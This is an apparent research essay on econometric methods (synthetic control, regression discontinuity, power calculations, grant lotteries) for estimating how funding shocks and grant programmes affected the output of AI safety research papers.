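Even a synthetic control that matched AI safety perfectly up to 2022 would not by itself separate the effect of losing FTX money from the effect of ChatGPT. Ideally, the donor fields would have reacted to ChatGPT as AI safety did but lost no FTX money.

ChatGPT transformed topics close to language models, such as dialogue systems and text generation, perhaps even more than it transformed AI safety. It changed more distant topics, such as the theory of optimisation, much less, and a synthetic control made from them would predict how AI safety would have grown without the collapse or ChatGPT. The prediction therefore depends heavily on how much weight language topics get. Suppose language topics quadrupled from 2022 to 2023 while the others grew by 30%, and the analyst matches growth since 2022.

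| Weight on language topics | Predicted safety papers in 2023 | "Effect" of the collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 62 | +39 |
| 30% | 101 | 0 |
| 60% | 140 | −39 |

A synthetic control would choose between these rows using their counts from 2019–22, before ChatGPT was available. Small differences in those counts, perhaps a few papers in 2020, would determine whether the collapse appeared to help or harm the field.

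Donors outside computer science would also be affected by ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues describe a study of more than 2.1 million records from four preprint repositories, which found that authors submitted and revised papers faster after ChatGPT's release, particularly in computational fields. Studies of programmers face the same difficulty. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development (2024)*, which applies a relative of synthetic control to data from the code-sharing site GitHub, cites research that found that the number of questions about Python fell relative to R after ChatGPT's release. Users of both programming languages had access to ChatGPT, so the comparison could measure only a difference in its effects.

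### Mathematics on arXiv

The arXiv study by Nee and colleagues is the closest recent use of the method on research output. They built a synthetic control for mathematics from a weighted mix of other arXiv sections, choosing the weights from monthly data up to December 2025. The control predicted 42,113 entries for January to August 2026, and the actual number was 47,127, which is the 11.9% gap mentioned earlier.

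The study has a much longer history and far larger counts than the safety data, but its result still falls just short of the usual threshold. Mathematics had the largest ratio of later to earlier error among 15 sections, so p = 1/15 = 0.067, the lowest value the test could give. If the pool had included five more well-fitting sections and mathematics had still ranked first, p would have been 0.05.

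They also repeated the analysis with placebo dates, as if the change had come in an earlier year. The gaps were 1.1% for 2023, 1.9% for 2024 and −6.6% for 2025. In the main analysis, which used 2025 to choose the weights, the gap for that year was only −1.9%. A synthetic control's errors in the years used to choose its weights are therefore a poor guide to how well it forecasts. The 11.9% gap is still almost twice the largest placebo gap, which suggests that something unusual happened in 2026.

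Nee and colleagues list changes in who submits, expected policy changes and popular new topics as possible causes, besides better models and growing experience with them.

An appendix to *The Revenue of Finance Journals (2025)* shows that the length of the history can matter in publication data. The paper uses synthetic controls to estimate how many extra papers came from what it calls an ecosystem of finance journals. Shortening the early period from nine years (2010–18) to five (2014–18) changed the total only slightly but changed the estimates for individual journals more. Most of the extra papers came from four journals either way. A study of one research field is like a study of one journal, because it has no other estimates to average out the errors.

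### Monthly counts and better weights

The obvious fix for the safety data is to count preprints monthly. January 2019 to October 2022 spans 46 months, and a combination of 19 topics is very unlikely to match 46 unrelated points by chance. Monthly counts would also show the bursts of preprints around conference deadlines, which safety shares with other machine-learning topics.

But the smaller counts add noise. A field with 48 papers a year has 4 a month, and chance typically moves a count of 4 by 50%. A broad preprint dataset might contain 20 safety papers a month, which would reduce this to 22%. Abadie suggests smoothing noisy series before matching them, but smoothing blurs the date of the shock. High and low months also tend to come in runs, so the 46 points aren't independent.

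Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, combine the method with difference-in-differences. Their weighted donors need only run parallel to the treated unit before the shock, at any constant distance from it. They also weight the earlier periods, giving more to those that best predict the donors' later output. With weights wⱼ for donors and vₜ for earlier periods, the estimate is

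effect = (Y₁,after − Σ vₜ·Y₁ₜ) − Σ wⱼ·(Yⱼ,after − Σ vₜ·Yⱼₜ)

where "after" means the average over the periods after the shock.

In a November 2020 draft, Arkhangelsky and colleagues applied three methods to the California data.

| Method | Effect on packs per person per year | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

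They argue that when the second and third estimates differ, the third is often more credible. It is half the size of the first and not quite significant at the 5% level. These estimates come from the method's showcase example, which has 19 years of history and 38 donors, so estimates for AI safety would presumably vary at least as much.

For AI safety, the combined method would help with differences in size, since a topic with 300 papers could serve as a donor for one with 48, but not if safety was growing faster than every donor. Weighting earlier periods would also help little, because no month before ChatGPT resembles the months after it. If all that weight fell on 2022, the method would amount to ordinary difference-in-differences with a more carefully chosen comparison group. If the weighted donors then grew by 50% in 2023, the estimate on a log scale would be log(101/48) − log(1.5)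 = 0.34, which would mean that the collapse raised output by 40%.

Bias-corrected versions adjust for an imperfect match by using the donors to estimate how early differences predict later ones. For example, safety papers grew by 75% a year from 2019 to 2022, and the best synthetic control might have grown by only 50%. If every extra 10 percentage points of early growth among donors went with 4 extra points in 2023, the correction would add 10 points to the predicted growth, or about 5 papers. This is sensible when the mismatch is small. When it is large, the correction assumes that a pattern among slower-growing topics also holds for one that grew faster than any of them. The original method restricted the weights to prevent this kind of extrapolation.

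A related version of synthetic control by Abadie and Jérémy L'Hour penalises donors that are individually unlike the treated unit. It would favour topics that each resemble AI safety over a mix of dissimilar topics that resemble it only on average, but such topics may not exist.

An analyst can detect accidental matches by rerunning the analysis with a placebo date, earlier than the real event. Abadie's example is an estimate of how German reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's income per person. When the analysis placed reunification in 1980, synthetic West Germany still followed the real one until about 1990, when a gap appeared. With monthly preprint counts, an analyst could pretend that FTX had collapsed in November 2021. If a large gap opened over the following year, the synthetic control would be unreliable. With the yearly data, the analyst would have only three points for choosing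 the weights in this test.

Another useful check is to repeat the analysis with each important donor removed in turn. If removing one language topic changes the estimated effect of the collapse from −39 to +39, the result mostly reflects that topic.

### Two shocks in one gap

All these repairs make it easier to predict AI safety's output from its past, but the collapse and ChatGPT would still be in the same gap:

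gapₜ = fₜ + (cₜ − Σ wⱼ·cⱼₜ) + noise

Here fₜ is the effect of the collapse on safety papers, cₜ is ChatGPT's effect on them, and cⱼₜ is ChatGPT's effect on donor topic j. As with the trend estimates, many combinations of the collapse's effect and ChatGPT's effect would produce the same gap. A longer history reduces the noise, and better weights improve the match before November 2022, but neither identifies the size of the bracketed term.

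Abadie and colleagues' proof that a long, close match keeps a synthetic control's bias small requires the hidden influences, λ, to have varied before the shock. Otherwise an analyst can't tell from the early data whether the donors share the traits that those influences act on. Widespread public use of chatbots hardly varied before ChatGPT, because there was almost none. Researchers had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, from 2020, so an analyst could check which topics grew after its release. But far fewer people used it, and a topic's response to GPT-3 may be a poor guide to its response to ChatGPT.

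Separating the two would require donor fields that ChatGPT affected in the same way as AI safety, or a shock that affected some safety researchers but not others.

### Countries instead of topics

The method might work better for a national funding programme. The treated unit would be one country's safety research, and the donors would be safety research in other countries. New models reach most countries at about the same time, so much of their effect would cancel. Some would remain, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China and countries differ in how many researchers can switch to safety research.

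The US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million of safety awards would be a candidate for a synthetic control because most of the money stays in the United States, but the effect would be tiny. ETO's broad dataset has about 2,000 safety articles a year with US authors. If each of the eleven funded projects published five articles a year, they would add 55, an increase of less than 3%. Chance alone moves a count of 2,000 by about 2%, and real shocks to the field would move it much more. The UK's Alignment Project is larger relative to its country's research, but it funds researchers abroad, so some of the comparison countries would also receive funding.

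Synthetic control weights depend only on data from before the shock, so for future shocks, analysts can publish them before the results exist. They lacked this advantage in 2022. Few papers from Coefficient Giving's August 2026 commitments can have appeared yet, so a group that published its donor pool and weights this autumn couldn't later choose the version that made the grants look best. It would still have to explain how much of any gap came from models released after the grants.

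## Would comparing funded and rejected applicants work better?

A grant competition affects some safety researchers and not others. A near-miss comparison uses applicants just below a funding cut-off as the comparison group for those just above it. Both groups tend to work on similar problems, and new language models, conference growth, public attention and arXiv's new rules reach both at the same time, so the effects of those changes should largely cancel out.

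The formal version is a regression discontinuity design, which depends on the funder having scored the applications. High scorers would probably publish more than low scorers with or without a grant. But if nobody got a grant, expected output should rise smoothly with the score, without a jump at the exact point where the money would have run out. The usual model is

Yᵢ = a + τ·Dᵢ + b·(Sᵢ − c) + d·Dᵢ·(Sᵢ − c) + eᵢ

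Yᵢ is applicant i's later output, Sᵢ is the applicant's score, c is the cut-off, and Dᵢ is 1 at or above the cut-off and 0 below it. The terms b and d let output rise with the score at a different rate on each side of the cut-off, and eᵢ is everything else that affects output. The jump at the cut-off, τ, is the effect of a grant on an applicant who scores right at the cut-off.

Suppose a funder gives grants to everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, and each extra point goes with 0.1 more papers whether or not there is a grant. Applicants who scored 68 or 69 publish 3.0 papers on average, and those who scored 70 or 71 publish 3.6. The two-point gap in scores accounts for 0.2 papers, so the grant added the other 0.4. If an analyst instead compared all funded applicants, who scored 80 on average, with all rejected ones, who scored 50, the gap would include 3 papers that the grant didn't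 cause.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff doesn't require parallel trends. It assumes that applicants can't manipulate which side of the cutoff they fall on, and that nothing except the grant changes at the cutoff.

### One more paper, or twice as many

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) suit the method unusually well. Committees score the applications, and each institute funds them in rank order until its budget runs out, at a cutoff score called the payline. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used all applications for standard research grants from 1980 to 2000 and compared applicants on either side of the paylines. A grant was worth roughly $1.7 million, but winning one led to only about one more paper over the next five years, a 7% increase on a baseline of 14. They attribute the small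 effect to competition in the market for research funding, which means that a scientist who loses an NIH grant usually finds other money.

Soviet scientists had much less chance of finding other funding after 1991. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to basic scientists who applied and had published at least three papers in qualifying journals since 1988. Ganguli used that rule as the cut-off in *Saving Soviet Science* (2011). She thought scientists with two papers might differ too much from those with three, so she compared scientists by the date of their earliest relevant paper. A physicist with one paper in 1988 and two in 1992 qualified, while a physicist with one in 1987 and two in 1992 just missed.

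Many eligible scientists didn't apply, so crossing the line raised the share with a grant by only 15 percentage points. Average output in 1994–97 jumped by about 0.4 papers. When only some people above a cut-off get the treatment, the estimate becomes

effect per grant = jump in output / jump in the share with a grant

which here implies more than two and a half papers per grant. Ganguli's regression, which allows for a slope on each side of the line, gives 1.9 papers on a baseline of 1.7. For 1998–2002 it gives another 2.9 on a baseline of 1.9. As a placebo test, she repeated the exercise at a threshold of four papers, where everyone on both sides was eligible, and found no jump in either grants or papers.

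At the margin, she puts the cost at about $100 per additional paper. Dividing Jacob and Lefgren's figures the same way gives $1.7 million, or 17,000 times as much. Part of this ratio is the price of labour, since $500 paid a scientist for a year. The grants also kept people in science, whereas an NIH applicant who misses the payline usually still has a job. Among scientists just below the cut-off, only half were still publishing in 1998–2002, and a grant raised that share by 40 percentage points.

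The results within the former Soviet Union support the explanation about other funding. Moscow had more alternative funders and better-paid jobs outside science. The effect on papers in 1994–97 was similar in Moscow and elsewhere, but in later years it was much larger outside Moscow and not statistically significant inside it. Ganguli's published version of *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) also attributes the high returns to the scarcity of other money.

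Evidence from Britain is harder to explain. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) compares successful and unsuccessful applicants, using statistical weights rather than a cut-off to make the two groups alike. Winners had much more research income afterwards, but the groups did not differ significantly in publications or citations. If rejected applicants had simply replaced the money, their incomes should have caught up too. The extra income may have paid for work that takes longer to publish, or the weights may have missed some difference between the groups.

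In early 2023, alignment researchers probably had only a few other funders to turn to, which made their situation closer to the Moscow case than to the NIH case. By late 2026, the field has moved much closer to the NIH case, at least for established groups. An estimate from one period could therefore be a poor guide to the other.

### Adding up a whole research area

Comparing funded and rejected applicants can understate a grant's effect on the field, because another funder may support the rejected applicants. Suppose three researchers each publish 3 papers with a grant and 1 without, and two funders can each afford one grant. Funder A picks Xena and rejects Yusuf. Funder B then picks Yusuf, and Zoe gets nothing. Xena and Yusuf both publish 3 papers, so comparing them gives an effect of zero for A's grant. But without A, B could have funded only one of the three, and the total would have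 been 5 papers instead of 7. A's grant added 2 papers, which the comparison misses because it leaves out Zoe.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) deal with this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by adding up near misses across research areas. They define an area as a disease, a scientific approach and a year, such as cancer and cell signalling in 1995. In a narrow window around the payline, they treat each application as having an even chance of success, so they expect an area to win half of them. In their stylised example, cell signalling has five cancer applications in the window, each for $2 million, so its expected funding is $5 million. Only two succeed, so it gets $4 million, a "windfall" of minus $1 million. Tumour physiology has the same expected funding but gets $6 million.

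These windfalls are close to random, and Azoulay and colleagues use them to estimate how extra money affects a research area. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or roughly one for every two to three NIH grants. The count included all private patents that drew on similar research, even those that cited no NIH-funded work, so it would not have risen if public money had only replaced company money. Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, and a study confined to that disease would have missed them.

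The three studies estimate different effects, so they don't contradict each other. Jacob and Lefgren estimate the effect of a grant on an applicant with other options, Ganguli estimates it for applicants with very few, and Azoulay and colleagues estimate the effect of more money on everyone in an area, including companies. The last effect is closest to the question about alignment funding, but estimating it requires many areas and many applications near the funding line. If the Alignment Project's 101 finalists fell into ten research areas, each would have about ten finalists and perhaps four near misses. The windfalls would mostly be a single project in a single year.

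### The unfunded finalists

The Alignment Project would have to rely on the simpler comparison of applicants. UK AISI funded 60 of its 101 finalists, which leaves about 41 unfunded. These finalists are a much better comparison group than the other 700 or so applicants, whom AISI rejected earlier after assessing relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Most of these qualities probably predict how many papers applicants publish.

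But the 41 aren't all near misses, because some presumably ranked near the bottom. An outside analyst would need the final ranking to tell who was close. There may be no single ranking, because expert reviewers assessed the proposals before a moderation board considered them. A board might pass over a strong proposal because it had already chosen two like it, and a partner might want to fund a particular discipline. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of NIH training awards, warns that regression discontinuity doesn't fit many scientific funding systems. In the process it examines, programme staff have discretion over the awards after peer review.

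AISI may have a better comparison group than any outsider could assemble. The fund nearly doubled between its launch and the awards, so the extra money must have moved the cut-off. If AISI ranked the finalists before the new donors joined, it would know which projects it could fund only because of the extra money. Comparing those projects with the highest-ranked unfunded ones would come close to showing what the extra £12 million achieved.

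Shortlisted applicants also worked with AISI staff to improve their budgets, execution plans and theories of change (their accounts of how the work would lead to the result they wanted). Funded and unfunded finalists both had this help, so comparing them isolates the effect of the award. That comparison would understate the effect of the whole programme if the help also improved the unfunded projects, for example by making it easier for them to win money elsewhere. Comparing winners with applicants who never reached the shortlist would instead attribute the effect of the help to the money.

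### How large an effect could 101 projects reveal?

Even with perfect records, the groups are small. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would usually find. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ projects, it is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂)

where σ² is the variance of the number of papers per project. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Suppose an average project publishes 2 papers over the study period, with a variance of 4. For 60 funded and 41 unfunded finalists, this gives

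2.8 × √(4/60 + 4/41) ≈ 1.13 papers

or 57% of the mean. The grants would have to raise output by more than half before a study could count on noticing.

For two groups of equal size, the number of projects needed in each to detect a difference of δ papers is

n = 2 × σ² × 2.8² / δ²

A 20% effect is 0.4 papers, so each group would need n = 2 × 4 × 7.84 / 0.16 = 392 applicants, almost four times the entire shortlist.

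| Comparison | Projects in each group | Minimum detectable effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project finalists | 60 and 41 | 1.1 papers (57%) |
| The 20 projects closest to the line on each side | 20 and 20 | 1.8 papers (89%) |
| Winners and all unsuccessful applicants | 60 and 740 | 0.75 papers (38%) |
| Enough to detect a 20% effect | 392 and 392 | 0.4 papers (20%) |

Using all 740 unsuccessful applicants reduces the noise only a little, because most of what remains comes from the 60 winners. It also brings back the selection problem that the near-miss comparison was supposed to solve.

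The variance of 4 is a guess. If papers arrived independently and at the same rate for every project, the variance would equal the mean, 2, and the detectable effect would be 40%. If a few large groups produced most of the papers, the variance might be 8 and the detectable effect 80%. The calculation also assumes that projects are independent, that both groups have the same variance, and that the analyst can find everyone's papers.

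The calculation is also optimistic because it compares two averages and ignores scores. A regression discontinuity estimates a slope on each side of the funding cutoff and the jump between them at the cutoff. If scores are spread evenly within each group, estimating the slopes doubles the standard error. The detectable effect for the 60 and 41 finalists then rises to about 2.3 papers, more than an average project publishes.

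Adjusting for past output can recover some of this precision. If the correlation between a team's earlier and later output is 0.7, the adjustment cuts the unexplained variance to 1 − 0.7² = 51% of what it was. The smallest detectable effect in the simple comparison then falls from 57% to about 41%, and detecting a 20% effect would take about 200 projects in each group instead of 392.

If alignment grants doubled output, as Ganguli found in another field, each project would produce 2 more papers, and a comparison of the Alignment Project's finalists would almost certainly detect the increase. If they raised output by 7%, as Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH grants, the increase would be 0.14 papers per project, and detecting it would take about 3,200 projects in each group. In that case, no near-miss study of alignment grants will detect their effect on paper counts.

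Small studies also tend to overstate the effects they detect. If the grants raised output by 20%, a comparison of 60 and 41 projects would have only about a 17% chance of producing a significant result. To be significant, an increase would have to be at least 0.79 papers, roughly twice the true effect. A funder that published only encouraging evaluations would therefore report effects that were much too large.

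In *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, Saygitov (2014) studied Russian medical researchers on about this scale. In the 2007 competition, 24 of 149 junior applicants and 22 of 41 senior ones won grants. With the mean and variance assumed here, those comparisons could detect effects of 62% and 88% respectively. Saygitov notes that the results of earlier studies vary considerably, as one would expect from small samples even if every grant had the same effect.

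Combining programmes would increase the number of applicants. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes another competition, the Systemic Safety Grants, which received over 300 applications, shortlisted 82 and funded 20. Adding the shortlisted projects would bring the totals to 80 funded and 103 unfunded, and lower the smallest detectable effect to 42%. But many of the added projects deal with subjects such as misinformation, workplace automation or hospital software, and few of their papers would count as alignment research. Some people may also have applied to both programmes, and could be in the comparison group for one and the funded group for the other.

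### A bar that moved

The Long-Term Future Fund makes many more grants than AISI, most of them smaller. In *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), its managers report making 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. They rated applications numerically and raised their funding bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects of this kind. They say the new bar would have excluded 28% of their earlier 2022 grants, assuming the ratings were consistent.

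That 28% is useful because those applications would have won money before the bar rose but not after. But comparing those from early 2022 with similarly rated ones from 2023 is another before-and-after comparison, and ChatGPT was released between the two periods. An analyst could subtract the change among applicants who were above both bars, which would remove any change the two groups share. The figures below are invented.

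| Rating | Applied in early 2022 | Applied in 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above both bars | 3.0 papers, with a grant | 4.5 papers, with a grant | +1.5 |
| Between the bars | 2.0 papers, with a grant | 2.8 papers, without one | +0.8 |

The estimated effect of missing out on a grant is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 papers. This is difference-in-differences again, so it depends on parallel trends. The loss is much smaller in ratios, because output rose 1.5-fold in the top row and 1.4-fold in the bottom one. The pool of applicants was also changing. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023, and a newcomer drawn in by chatbots might get the same rating as an experienced researcher for different reasons.

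Comparing applicants on either side of the bar within the same few months avoids this. The fund may have accidentally created a better comparison in 2023, when it put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its bar on hold until it knew how much money it would have. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff for the hold had all qualified for a grant. They faced the same models and deadlines, and differed mainly in whether they had to wait. Those who waited may have taken other jobs or put off their projects, so the comparison would measure the effect of uncertainty about funding as well as the effect of the money.

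Papers would be a poor outcome measure for many of these grants, because the fund also paid for a prediction-market platform, a podcast, workshops and reading-group-style meetups. Excluding those grants would make the comparison fairer but would also shrink the sample.

### Other funders and the last project over the line

Rejected applicants often have other funding. In alignment, one person may also hold several overlapping grants. The Long-Term Future Fund supported the researcher Alexander Turner in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and approved two more grants connected with him in 2023. It paid half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend while another organisation, MIRI, paid the rest. If either researcher had narrowly missed one of these grants, they would still have been a poor example of an unfunded researcher.

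If half of the Alignment Project's unfunded finalists find equivalent money within a few months, the difference in output between funded and unfunded finalists will show only half the effect of having a grant. Detecting that effect will then take four times as many projects. An analyst who knows about the other money can divide the difference in output by the difference between the two groups' funded shares, as in Ganguli's study, but this increases the noise by the same factor. Leaving out the rejected applicants who found other money would be worse, because they are probably the strongest.

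Comparing funded and rejected applicants can overstate the benefit of funding if a funded team hires from a team that narrowly missed getting a grant. The hiring widens the gap between the two teams without adding to the field. This is more likely in alignment than in medicine because alignment has so few experienced people to hire.

A near-miss study also measures the effect of funding projects that barely qualified, which may differ from the effect of a typical grant. Suppose the Alignment Project's 20 best projects each produced 3 extra papers, the next 20 produced 1 each, and the last 20 produced none. The programme would have added 80 papers, but even a perfect near-miss study would find no effect. That result would help a funder decide whether to add ten projects like the last 20, but it would not justify closing the programme.

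### What funders could arrange in advance

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. The cleanest way to prevent them is a lottery among proposals that reviewers can't confidently rank. AISI could have funded the 40 strongest finalists outright, rejected the 21 weakest and drawn 20 winners from the 40 in between. Random selection would have made the 20 winners and the 20 losers alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded, so there would have been no need to estimate a slope. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy have both drawn lots among proposals that passed review.

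One round, with 20 funded and 20 unfunded applicants, could detect only an effect of 89% or more. Five rounds would lower this to about 40%. The Long-Term Future Fund could collect data faster. It receives 90 applications a month, so if one in ten went into the lottery and half of those won, each group would grow by about 54 a year. Detecting a 20% effect would then take around seven years, or four with the adjustment for past output. Several funders sharing one protocol could do it sooner, but the models would still change in that time, and the effect of a grant might too.

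If the money will run out anyway, somebody near the line has to lose, and the lottery only changes who, though people object that a funder shouldn't leave important research to chance. How many papers the lottery loses depends on how well reviewers can rank similar proposals. If the better half of the 40 would add 1.1 papers each with a grant and the other half 0.9, choosing 20 at random instead of the better half loses 2 papers. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* reports that peer review predicts later success, so the lottery should stay narrow. A funder could have two panels rank the proposals independently and draw lots only where they disagree about whether a proposal belongs above the line. It should also remove any project with serious safety concerns before the draw.

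The objection is much stronger when a funder is limited by staff rather than money. Coefficient Giving's AI teams, for example, say they are short of people to vet projects. Holding back a good grant to create a comparison group would be hard to defend in that situation. The funder could instead randomise the order in which it investigates applications it can't get to immediately. Some applicants would wait longer than others, as they would anyway, but the order would no longer depend on who looked most promising or knew somebody at the fund.

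This is a form of staggered start in which everyone who passes review gets the money, but on dates the funder picks at random. In the earlier example of publication lag, funding adds 20 papers' worth of research a year. With those numbers, a one-year delay gives the following pattern.

| Extra papers visible | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups that start at once | 4 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
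| Groups that start a year later | 0 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Gap | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The gap is largest in the second year, after both sets of groups have started, and totals one year's research over the whole period. A six-month delay would halve that total. Delays also hurt some people more than others. A university team can often wait, but someone who needs a stipend to pay rent will take another job. The fairest version would randomise only among applicants who say either date suits them, which limits the result to people who can be flexible.

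Publishing scores would be cheaper, and it would allow near-miss studies even where a funder refuses to use a lottery. But rejected applicants may not want colleagues to see how they did, and reviewers may become less candid. Removing names wouldn't protect 41 finalists in a small field, because a one-line description would identify many of them. Even successful applicants sometimes want privacy, and 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees asked it not to publish reports on their grants. Funders could give the scores to an independent evaluator under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results.

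Funders should at least keep the applications and their scores. The Soros foundation's staff scored scientists for a second grant, which gave $1,000 to a research team, but the scores and original applications were later destroyed. Ganguli had to reconstruct eligibility from a publication database, and for the team grant she matched similar scientists instead of using the cut-off.

Pre-registration means publishing the analysis plan before the results exist. For a grant programme, the plan would specify the main outcome, the databases, the number of years and how to treat papers with many authors. It should also give the minimum detectable effect, so that nobody later takes a failure to find an effect as proof that there was none. The plan binds only the evaluator, so fixing the outcome would not penalise good projects for changing direction, as researchers might fear. A team that abandons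 its original idea and writes two papers on a better one would still get credit for both.

The evaluator also has to follow rejected applicants, who, unlike grantees, don't owe the funder a final report and may have stopped answering its emails. AISI could use the application form to ask all applicants for permission to track their public work for three years, whatever the decision, and then search the same databases for both groups.
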